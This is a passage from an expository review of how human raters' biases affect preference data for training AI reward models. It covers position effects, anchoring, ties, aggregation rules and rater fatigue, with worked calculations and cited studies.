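Choosing also adds a distortion. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, 1988, reprinted 2012) compared choice with matching, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. People favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more when choosing than when matching, which is known as the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* also found the effect when people said how strongly they preferred an option. When people rated the options, they favored the one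 that was better on the most important attribute less than in choice but more than in matching.

If raters regard accuracy as the most important quality of a response, the prominence effect would make them choose a slightly more accurate answer over a much clearer one more often than their own trade-offs would justify. Asking raters whether a response is "much better" or "slightly better" would probably not help, because judgments of preference strength showed the effect too. It is uncertain whether this is an error, because nobody has established that matching reveals people's true trade-offs and choice distorts them.

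### Judging together and judging alone

In the betting experiments, people saw two bets side by side when they chose and one at a time when they set prices. The reversals could have come from the change in task or the change in presentation. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) separated these two causes in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* by reviewing studies in which people answered the same question whether they saw the options together or one at a time.

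In one of these, participants said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among participants who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered less, $26,800 against $32,700. Both groups answered by naming a salary, so the reversal came from whether they saw the candidates together or alone.

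Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easily people can judge each attribute in isolation. A grade of 4.9 out of 5 is plainly good, but few people know whether writing 70 programs is a lot until they see that another candidate has written 10. People therefore give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone when they see the options together.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* found that people preferred risky gambles when they saw them separately and safe ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or setting prices. This suggests that much of the classic reversal comes from how people see the options rather than from the kind of answer they give.

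Comparing two responses can correct errors that raters make when they score each one alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of tableware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and some broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Similarly, a rater scoring responses alone might give a list of twelve good suggestions and one weak one a lower score than a list with only nine of the good ones.

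A chatbot's users usually see one response at a time. A rater comparing two responses may choose one because it cites fourteen sources and the other cites nine, a difference that a user reading either response alone would never notice. Comparison is better for finding which response has more in it, but separate ratings come closer to the user's situation when the aim is to predict how satisfied a user will be. Comparison can lead everyone who sees the same pair to give too much weight to differences that matter little.

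### A crowd that chose badly and estimated well

Football scores can show whether choosing makes a crowd less accurate because they provide a right answer, which bets and salaries do not. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 on professional American football (NFL) games.

The fans bet against point spreads. If the spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than 7. The spreads in the experiment made underdogs the better bet. Even fans who knew this picked favourites more often than underdogs, and their bias grew as the season went on. But when the crowd estimated how many points one team would win by, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate.

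A likely reason is that fans deciding whether the favourite will beat the spread answer the easier question of who will win. A fan who expects the favourite to win by 5 should bet on the underdog if the spread is 7, but the thought that the favourite will win comes first and feels like an answer. A fan who has to write down "5" can see that it is less than 7. Experience didn't correct the bias, and Simmons and colleagues think this is because fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their trust in their intuition.

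Larger crowds don't seem to correct it either. Shank found in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* that the share of NFL wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because popular games may attract more casual bettors.

The football result shows that a format can create a shared bias that survives money, practice and a large crowd, but not that choosing between two responses creates one. A bet against a spread compares one quantity with a threshold, and in this experiment the threshold was unfair to one side. Raters comparing two answers have no threshold, and no final score to show later who was right. The nearest equivalent to estimating a margin is saying how much better one response is, as raters did for HelpSteer3. That might make a rater stop and weigh an attractive answer against an accurate one.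 But asking for a number doesn't ensure this, since response length and order still affected the 100-point ratings that Broukhim and colleagues collected.

### Ratings and choices of the same responses

Bansal and colleagues tested whether separate scores for AI responses agree with raters' choices between the same responses. They converted the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4, and raters choosing between responses could also call them equal. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of the 500 pairs judged by people.

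This figure overstates the conflict. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when people give so many 7s on a seven-point scale. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. Two raters using the same format disagree about as often. The rate was 27% for InstructGPT, and 37% between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Ordinary noise could therefore account for much of the disagreement.

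A later stage of the study is better evidence that the format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. Human raters judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored responses separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The advantage of training on choices disappeared when the test used scores, which suggests the reward model had learned something specific to choosing. The models are very old, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones.

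More recent data suggest that people's scores and choices can be consistent. Broukhim and colleagues had each rater score two responses and then name a winner or a tie. When raters of text named a winner, their two scores differed by an average of 41.7 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 points when they declared a tie. However, they had just scored both responses, so they may have chosen the higher-scoring one to be consistent.

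Asking for more than a single choice can also make the task harder. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained raters pick the best of five summaries, and then rank as many of the top ones as they liked. Average agreement (κ) fell from 0.59 for picking to 0.46 for ranking. The ranking interface was unfamiliar to the raters, and κ rose to 0.52 over the last 100 documents, so the ranking task may not have caused the whole drop.

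### What happens to near-ties

Even good raters make many mistakes when two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers a case where the quality gap between responses, measured in log-odds, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Raters in this case label only 67.5% of pairs correctly. The paper proposes comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. A rater's general severity would still cancel out, but their opinion of a topic would not, since it would affect only one of the responses.

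When raters have to choose, their biases can decide the pairs on which they have no preference. Suppose 40% of raters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% have no preference. If the undecided raters split evenly, A wins 55% of the choices. If 70% of the undecided raters pick B because it is longer, A wins only 49%. A majority vote among many raters would then enlarge B's lead.

Adding a tie option keeps these guesses out of the data, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training because the usual formula cannot use a pair with no winner. In the example, dropping the ties leaves A with 57% of the remaining choices and raises the measured gap from 0.20 to 0.29 in log-odds. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives A 55% and keeps the gap at 0.20.

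Allowing ties also brings back a difference that forced choice removes, because some raters call two responses equal more readily than others. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people called ties in 30.9% of comparisons and GPT-3.5 did in 47.1%. Some of GPT-3.5's ties were position effects, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever it changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses. The threshold for naming a winner can also depend on the medium. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, the average score difference when raters named a winner was 27.9 points for responses they listened to and 41.7 for text.

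Forced choice has the advantage of recording faint preferences from some raters who would otherwise click "equal", and they add up over thousands of pairs. Whether forcing a choice is worthwhile depends on how much these preferences reflect the responses' quality and how much they reflect length or position.

A statistical model can also allow for ties after the data are collected. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring item a more than 50% chance of winning, however small the difference in scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) instead learns the relationship between scores and probabilities from the data, and requires only that a larger difference never lowers the probability. Its model can give exactly 50% for two items with different scores if there are too few comparisons to separate them. The paper then ranks items by their Borda count,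 which depends on their average chance of beating the others. Borda count also determines how ordinary reward models rank responses when raters want different things.

### One score for raters who disagree

Suppose a prompt has three responses. A is brief, B is detailed and C is long and rambling. Sixty percent of raters want brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want detail and rank them B, C, A. Each rater reports these preferences without error, which gives the following win rates:

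| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (detailed) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (rambling) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Of three responses, A, B and C, 60% of raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each pair gives B the highest score. The fitted scores have to reproduce each response's total number of wins, and B beats C so often that it has more wins in total than A. The model puts B ahead of A by about 0.31 in log-odds, so it predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A.

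The last column of the table is the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in order of Borda count if every pair is equally likely to appear, the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

How often the developer shows each pair can change the winner, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. In the example, A and B tie if half of all comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. A wins if more than half are between A and B, or if the developer leaves C out.

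More care or more raters wouldn't fix this, because nobody has made a mistake. Noise has a different effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters share the same underlying values and their random errors follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank responses by their average value to raters, as a developer would hope.

When people's needs differ, comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers one response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. The information slightly inconveniences the majority and matters a great deal to the rest, but each user's choice counts the same, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers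 prove that no method can always recover the average value of each response from such comparisons alone. Numerical ratings could in principle do so, but only if raters used the scale in the same way, so differences in their severity would matter again.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the raters who want brevity pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but people who care what a public chatbot says might.

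Real datasets rarely meet the conditions of the proof. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a reward model is trained on only a small sample of comparisons and has to generalise across prompts, which obscures the voting rule it follows. InstructGPT's data come closer to meeting the conditions than most, because each ranking supplied every possible pair once. When a prompt has only two responses, no third response can change the result directly. The effect could still arise across prompts if, for example, detailed answers were often paired with rambling ones and brief answers seldom were.

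Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing standards in one dataset. Raters judged some pairs in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which standard they had used. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. The combined result is roughly midway between the other two, so it doesn't show that the Borda count was the cause, but it does show how a reward model can fail to follow either standard even when raters have applied both correctly.

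## Presentation order: position in the pair and time in the session

A rater who compares two responses has to read one of them first. Even when both are on the screen, someone who reads English will probably start on the left, so the right-hand response is fresher in memory when the rater decides. A position effect is a tendency to favour a response because of where or when it appears within its pair. Developers control the order, so they can cancel this error by counterbalancing, or showing each response equally often in each position. A rater may also judge the fiftieth pair of a session differently from the first.

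### Why position matters

Position could help either response. Raters may read the first more carefully and treat it as the standard the second has to beat. The second may be easier to remember, and raters read it already knowing the first.

Research on "direction of comparison" suggests a more specific mechanism, in which people who see two options in turn tend to check the second against the first. They disregard shared features and pay more attention to features unique to the second option than to those unique to the first. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges studied this with student-government candidates and college courses that shared good features but had different faults, or shared faults but had different good features. Asking participants to list reasons before rating the options reduced the extra influence of the second option's unique features.

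The same mechanism can favour either position. In *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*, Hodges and Hollenstein asked students to compare film stars or fraternity members whom others had rated equally typical. Students judged the second person more atypical when the two differed in their atypical features, and more typical when they differed in their typical features.

Suppose a rater gives 1.5 times the normal weight to features found only in the second response. If A's unique strengths are worth 1 in log-odds and B's are worth 0.5, the true gap is 0.5. A leads by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 when it comes first and by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 when it comes second. If the responses differ in their flaws instead, with A's worth −0.5 and B's worth −1, the true gap is still 0.5, but A leads by 1 when it comes first and by 0.25 when it comes second.

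A dataset could therefore contain large position effects without an overall preference for either position. If half the pairs differ mainly in strengths and half mainly in flaws, raters might choose the first response about half the time even though order changed many of their choices.

### Evidence on first and last options

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson discovered the best-known position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's judgments with smell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The researchers found a similar effect when 378 people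 judged four different nightgowns, and guessed that shoppers hold off on choosing what they see early.

Other experiments have found that people favor the first option. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave 142 people two to five samples of wine, one at a time. The tasters expected different wines, but each person's samples were all the same. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. The first sample also did well in longer sequences, but with four or five samples the last one did too, mainly among people who knew more about wine.

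Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results by supposing that tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite and usually keep the favourite. If a new wine has a 30% chance of replacing the favourite, tasters choose the first of two wines 70% of the time. With five wines, they choose the first only 24% of the time, because it must be preferred in four comparisons. They choose the last 30% of the time, because it must be preferred in only one.

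This process could also produce a large position effect among four items and none between two, so the stockings result may not apply to pairs. If each new item had an even chance of displacing the favourite, shoppers would pick the last of four 50% of the time and the first 12.5% of the time, a ratio of four to one, even though no single comparison favoured either side. With only two items, each would be picked half the time. Nisbett and Wilson's data don't show whether shoppers chose this way.

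Asking raters to explain their choices probably won't reveal position effects. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then justified the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. People failed to detect 91% of these swaps, and the explanations they then wrote were as long as their genuine ones. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment tested whether people recognise their own choices, not whether they notice position.

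Philosophers dispute what the stockings study implies about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. But on either view, a rater who doesn't know that position affected a choice can't report it to the developer.

### Order effects among people who rate AI responses

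Few studies have measured position effects in people who compare AI responses. The most direct evidence comes from Broukhim and colleagues, who found that the second response had an advantage of about 2.6 points out of 100.

The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical response to a coherent one. Of the 94 who remained, 48 read the responses and 46 heard them in a synthetic voice. Each person compared two responses to each of up to 20 prompts. They read the conversation so far, then received the responses one after the other, in counterbalanced order. Listeners had to play each clip in full before they could replay it, while readers could reread freely.

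The 95% confidence interval for the second response's advantage ran from 0.6 to 4.7 points. The advantage was about half a point larger for text than for speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among listeners, it fell only slightly, to 2.3 points, when the researchers adjusted for how good each clip sounded. They also tested five smaller follow-up groups, who heard different voices or heard the earlier conversation read aloud. Four groups leaned toward the second response and one toward the first, but each had only 15 to 23 raters, too few for any one group to settle the question.

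An advantage of 2.6 points matters mainly when responses are close. It is slightly smaller than the average gap of 3.3 points between responses that readers called a tie. After allowing for differences between raters and between responses, individual scores still had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If these remaining variations are independent, a rater would score the second of two equally good responses higher about 54% of the time, a position effect of roughly 0.15 in log-odds.

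This advantage may not apply to responses displayed side by side, where raters can look back and forth. Broukhim and colleagues regard it as a general problem of presenting responses in sequence. Their listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second in only 23% of trials, so in most trials they relied on their memory of the first clip when making the final choice.

NVIDIA's data show a similar lean. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the pooled grades favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Response 2 therefore won 53% of the roughly 7,100 pairs that had a winner, a majority too large to be chance. Most of the difference came from pairs where one response was only slightly better. The researchers suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, but the percentages alone can't show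 which explanation is right.

In *PerSo* (2026), a study of how well models understand persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the examples human raters saw, so their choices don't show whether position influenced them.

Swapping the order is a better test because it leaves the responses unchanged. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. On average, human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and raters didn't particularly favor either option. A large position effect is therefore unlikely in that dataset, but the test could have missed a small one.

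In the error model, raters who see a pair in both orders can reverse their choice in two ways. They can pick whichever response appears first both times, or whichever appears second both times. The quality gap, d, helps the first-shown response in one order and hurts it by the same amount in the other, so it cancels from the ratio:

P(first-shown chosen twice) / P(second-shown chosen twice) = e^(d + γ) × e^(γ − d) = e^(2γ)

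A researcher can therefore estimate γ from the reversals alone, even if d varies from pair to pair. If γ is 0.15, one kind of reversal is only 1.35 times as common as the other. A study would need about 350 reversals to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If raters reverse fewer than 10% of their verdicts, the study would have to repeat more than 3,500 comparisons.

The formula also assumes that the two judgments are independent, which is not true if a rater remembers the first one. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, left human raters out of its test of position effects for this reason and invited other researchers to solve the problem. One solution is to show the two orders to different people, as Broukhim and colleagues did, but this requires more raters because people also differ in their preferences.

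### What counterbalancing preserves and what it shrinks

Suppose A is better than B by d = 0.5, and the favoured position adds γ = 1.5, which is ten times the rough estimate above so that the arithmetic is easy to see. When A holds the favoured position, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so A wins 88% of the time. When B holds it, the log-odds are 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so A wins 27% of the time. If each order is equally common, A wins 57.5% of the time overall. A Bradley–Terry model that ignored position would infer a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.5.

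Counterbalancing has kept A ahead but made its lead look 40% smaller. The table shows how this attenuation depends on the size of the position effect when the true gap is 0.5:

| Position effect (γ) | A wins in the favoured position | A wins in the other position | Average | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 66% | 59% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 61.6% | 0.47 |
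| 1.5 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52.3% | 0.09 |

The direction survives however large γ is. Write σ(z) for the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A's average share exceeds one half by

½ [σ(γ + d) − σ(γ − d)]

Since σ always rises with z, this is positive whenever d is. A large position effect, though, shrinks A's lead so much that a developer needs far more comparisons to detect it. An effect of the size suggested by Broukhim and colleagues' data reduces the lead only negligibly.

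Counterbalancing can also make raters look less reliable. With d = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, two raters who see a pair in the same order agree 70% of the time on average, because position biases them in the same direction. If each sees a randomly chosen order, they agree only 51% of the time. A developer who chose between the two designs by agreement would therefore show all raters the same order, leaving their shared bias in place.

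Broukhim and colleagues suggest that counterbalancing explains why agreement on their raters' choices was close to zero by one measure. Some of that low agreement arose because they labelled responses by position, so two people who preferred the same response but saw it in opposite positions counted as disagreeing.

When several raters vote on one pair, showing it to all of them in the same order can make the majority vote worse than a single rater's judgment. In the example, if five raters see the same order and the order varies only from pair to pair, the majority picks A 99% of the time when A holds the favoured position and 12% of the time when it doesn't. The average is 55.5%, compared with 57.5% for a single rater. If the developer randomises the order separately for each rater, the majority picks A 64% of the time.

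Always placing one model in the favoured position adds the position effect, γ, to its lead. A model that is worse by 0.5 would then win 73% of comparisons if γ = 1.5, and a model equal to its rival would win 54% even if γ were only 0.15. When γ is small, a model that holds the favoured position in 60% of comparisons gains about 0.2γ.

A reward model trained on such comparisons isn't given the positions, but it can learn to recognise the favoured model's style. It would then score that style highly wherever it appears, turning the position bias into a bias about content.

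### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

A developer who knows the order of every comparison can estimate the position effect instead of only averaging over it. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose in 1977:

log-odds of choosing A = score of A − score of B + γs

As before, s is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, so γ is negative if raters favour the second response. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) applies the model to chess, where playing white is an advantage. The order term there is α/2 instead of γ, so α is the full change in log-odds when the players swap colours.

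The order term removes the attenuation because the model then treats the two orders separately. In the example, A's win rates of 88% and 27% correspond to log-odds of 2 and −1. Their average, 0.5, is the true quality gap, and half their difference, 1.5, is the position effect. Averaging the win rates before converting to log-odds gives a gap of only 0.30.

Fitting the model requires a record of each response's position in every comparison. The baseball example in CRAN's *Package {BradleyTerry2}*, the manual for a program that fits such models, marks the home team with a 1 and the away team with a 0 in each game. Many preference datasets contain only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, so nobody can estimate γ from them.

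The order also has to vary. If one model's responses always came first, no calculation could separate that model's quality from the advantage of its position. Developers can randomize the order instead of showing every pair both ways. A reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so it can estimate a single γ across many different pairs if their order is random.

A model with the order term can also allow for ties. Glickman describes a version, proposed by Herbert David in 1988, that gives a tie its own probability without changing the odds of a win versus a loss. This version would suit datasets that let raters call two responses equal.

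Both versions assume that γ is the same for every pair. Glickman's own model instead lets the order effect vary with the players' average strength, on the theory that stronger players make better use of the first move. The evidence from chess is weak. In 11,802 games that didn't end in a draw, white's advantage may have risen slightly with the players' ratings.

Research on the direction of comparison gives a better reason to let γ vary for AI responses. If raters give extra weight to the second response's unique features, coming second helps a response when the two have different strengths and hurts it when they have different flaws. A single γ averages over these cases and may be near zero.

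Glickman's approach might capture the variation, but it needs a measure of how good a pair is overall. Ordinary reward-model scores don't provide this across prompts, because training on comparisons determines only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Separate ratings of each response, such as those collected for HelpSteer2, would help.

### Changes over a session

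Raters can also change as they work. Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people applied hate-speech labels less often to items they saw later. They may have become used to offensive language, raised their standard for what counts as hateful, or grown tired and started choosing the easier answer. (The item judged just before can also pull on a judgment, but that is a kind of anchor.)

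Some changes in raters over a session should affect comparisons less than separate labels. A rater who grows more lenient is more lenient toward both responses in a pair, so the change cancels, as a rater's overall severity does. If raters stop noticing offensive language, the change doesn't cancel, because the more offensive response benefits more. If they become careless, their choices depend less on quality, and the measured gaps between responses shrink.

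The order of the pairs affects whether changes in raters' judgment during a session average out. If every rater works through the same list, they all reach the last pairs when they are most tired. Adding raters then makes the answers to those pairs more precise without removing the effect of fatigue. If each rater gets the pairs in a different random order, fatigue affects every pair about equally.

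Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average scores over 20 prompts. Sessions lasted about 27 minutes for text and 47 for speech. Raters got faster over the session, especially those reading text, which the researchers attribute to practice. They conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable.

Their result is compatible with Beck and colleagues'. Broukhim and colleagues removed offensive and distressing material, so their raters had nothing of that kind to get used to. They also tested whether average scores changed, not whether raters could still tell a good response from a bad one. The attention check came at the start, before raters had much chance to tire.

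One of their follow-up groups shows why average scores can mislead. Its 22 raters listened to long conversations before judging the responses. Their average score was 82.5, higher than in the main study, but ten of them barely varied their scores, and the researchers found no measurable differences between responses among the faster half. A rater who gives every response an 82 has a stable average but contributes nothing to a preference dataset. The researchers can't tell whether the format caused this or they happened to recruit inattentive people.

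A better test of fatigue would compare early and late judgments of pairs with well-established answers. If raters were only becoming careless, their accuracy would fall, but their errors would not favour any type of response. If they were relying more on shortcuts, position or length would affect their choices more in the later judgments.

### Whether strain shifts many raters together

Paid raters may work for weeks or months under conditions that a one-hour study can't reproduce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that sustained psychological strain shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction. It suggests that people under strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and strong validation and delay advice.

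This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no direct evidence for it from people who compare AI responses. Its evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, who often see violent or abusive material, have high quotas and receive little support. Some of them may also do preference work for the same companies, or preference raters may see distressing prompts themselves. Public records don't show how common either situation is.

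The paper's arithmetic shows how large the effect could be if it exists. If raters make a fraction f of their judgments under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the pooled probability shifts by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%, a shift of about 0.12 in log-odds. The values of f and δ are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one.

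A shift of 0.12 from a preference for validating language is close in size to the position effect estimated from Broukhim and colleagues' data, but counterbalancing would not cancel it, because the preference applies whichever position the validating response is in.

Testing the hypothesis would require records of who made each judgment and when, what they had seen beforehand, and what other tasks they had been doing. Companies rarely publish these records. Researchers would also need to rule out changes in the prompts, models and instructions. The paper predicts that the preference for validation would grow with exposure to distressing material and be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness. If preferences stayed stable over time after those checks, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

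## Anchors: starting values, suggested answers and earlier items

A rating screen usually contains more than the two responses. It may also show a slider already set to a starting value, an example of a good answer, or an AI's opinion of which response is better. Each can act as an anchor and pull the rater's judgment toward it. As with other errors, this pull survives pooling if it depends on what the responses contain, as the pull of an AI's opinion does.

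### The rigged wheel

In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, though the number was irrelevant to the question.

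The basic anchoring effect is one of the most reliable in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to 36 groups of participants and found large effects on all four. Subtler versions are less reliable. A 2008 study reported that people's estimates shifted after they merely saw a number in passing, such as the one on an athlete's jersey, but later attempts to replicate such effects found little or nothing. Anchors may work only when raters attend to them, as they usually do with a slider handle or a suggested answer.

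Researchers disagree about why anchoring happens, and the explanations have different implications for comparisons. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust toward a sensible answer and stop too soon. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that when people consider whether the anchor might be right, they think mainly of reasons it could be. On that account, a rater who has read that response A is better would look first for A's strengths. People may also take the anchor as a hint, which is sensible if it comes from a good source. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that some anchors change how people use a scale rather than what they believe. Such an anchor could shift all of a rater's scores without changing which responses the rater chooses.

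### Where the slider starts

In *Where Should I Start?*, Liu and Conrad report four web-survey experiments on sliders, the largest with 3,744 people. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started at that value. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting value had no consistent effect.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, derive a formula for the pull. They assume that people weigh inaccuracy against the effort of moving the handle, and that both costs grow with the square of the distance. The best compromise is then

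reported position = (1 − λ) × intended position + λ × starting position

Here λ (lambda) is 0 for someone who moves the handle all the way to the intended answer, and it rises toward 1 as effort matters more. Subtracting one response's score from the other's gives

reported gap = (1 − λ) × intended gap + λ × (A's starting position − B's starting position)

If both sliders start in the same place, the last term is zero. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a rater means to give A 70 and B 60. The rater reports 66 and 58 if both sliders start at 50, and 56 and 48 if both start at 0. A leads by 8 points either way, so the shared starting point doesn't affect the gap, but the gap is smaller than the 10 points the rater intended.

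If each slider starts at its own random position between 0 and 100, the last term averages zero but typically adds an error of about 8 points to one rater's reported gap. This error is as large as the gap in the example but small compared with the existing noise. Individual scores in the study by Broukhim and colleagues varied by about 20 points for unexplained reasons, so the typical error in the difference between two scores would rise only from about 28 points to 29. A developer could avoid the added error by drawing one random position for each pair and using it for both sliders.

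Random starting positions also make the pull measurable. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimate each person's λ from how closely the reported positions follow those starting positions, then subtract the pull. Their estimates are noisy because each person moved only nine sliders.

The formula doesn't cover raters who move one slider handle and ignore the other. If both responses deserve an 80 but the second handle stays at 50, the first response wins by 30 points. If raters tend to neglect the second handle, this error is a position effect, and counterbalancing would cancel it.

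Researchers have tried two ways to stop people from leaving a slider's handle at its starting position. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) started the handle at a random position on every trial and made participants click or move it before continuing. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026) showed no handle until the participant clicked on the scale. Liu and Conrad found that, with the second approach, people left more questions unanswered on 101-point scales than on shorter ones.

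### PRISM's hidden numbers

A slider can also display the score as the rater moves it, and a rater who remembers giving the last response a 70 may give the next one a 70 without much thought. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, because the researchers wanted to avoid anchoring and to keep the scores in one conversation from depending on those in another.

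It is unknown whether hiding the numbers worked. The main text of the PRISM paper reports no comparison with a slider that showed them. Broukhim and colleagues adopted the same design for the same reason, also without a group that saw the numbers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, repeats the rationale.

The closest evidence comes from surveys of students at the University of Trento. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) found that students rounded their scores more often when the slider showed numbers. Hiding the numbers may therefore preserve some small preferences that rounding would erase, for example by turning scores of 68 and 72 into two 70s. But raters can still see where they left the last handle and line up the next one with it, so hiding the numbers probably only weakens the anchor.

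### Worked examples and the previous item

Instructions often include examples of answers labeled good or bad, and these labels can affect later ratings. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) reports a case from audio quality tests, which often include a deliberately degraded recording, which engineers call an "anchor", to mark the low end of the scale. One group of listeners rated recordings with the high frequencies removed substantially lower when these served as the anchor than when they appeared among other recordings of the same type. The study attributes this to the explicit mention of anchors during the listeners' training.

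An example that only teaches raters how to use the scale, such as "an answer like this deserves a 4", shifts the scores of both responses equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. But an example's content can also affect which response raters prefer. If every good example is long and full of bullet points, raters may come to prefer such answers in every pair. Adding more raters won't correct this, because they all read the same instructions.

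The previous item can raise or lower the rating of the next one. A mediocre response may look good after a terrible one (contrast), or the rater may give it a score close to the previous item's (assimilation). Both effects work mainly by shifting the rater's standard, which applies to both responses in the next pair, so most of the shift cancels when the rater compares them.

Choices can also depend on the previous choice. In 2016 Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to avoid repeating their last decision, whatever the merits of the next case. A rater who has picked the left-hand response four times in a row may feel that the right is due. Randomising which response appears on the left cancels this error across the dataset.

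An earlier pair can also change what a rater looks for. Someone who has just caught an invented citation will probably check the citations in the next pair. Showing each rater the pairs in a different random order spreads this extra scrutiny evenly across them, as it does fatigue.

### Other raters' answers

In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor added one positive vote to randomly chosen new comments on a news website where users vote comments up or down. The next person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to vote for it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. When the researchers added a negative vote instead, users tended to correct it.

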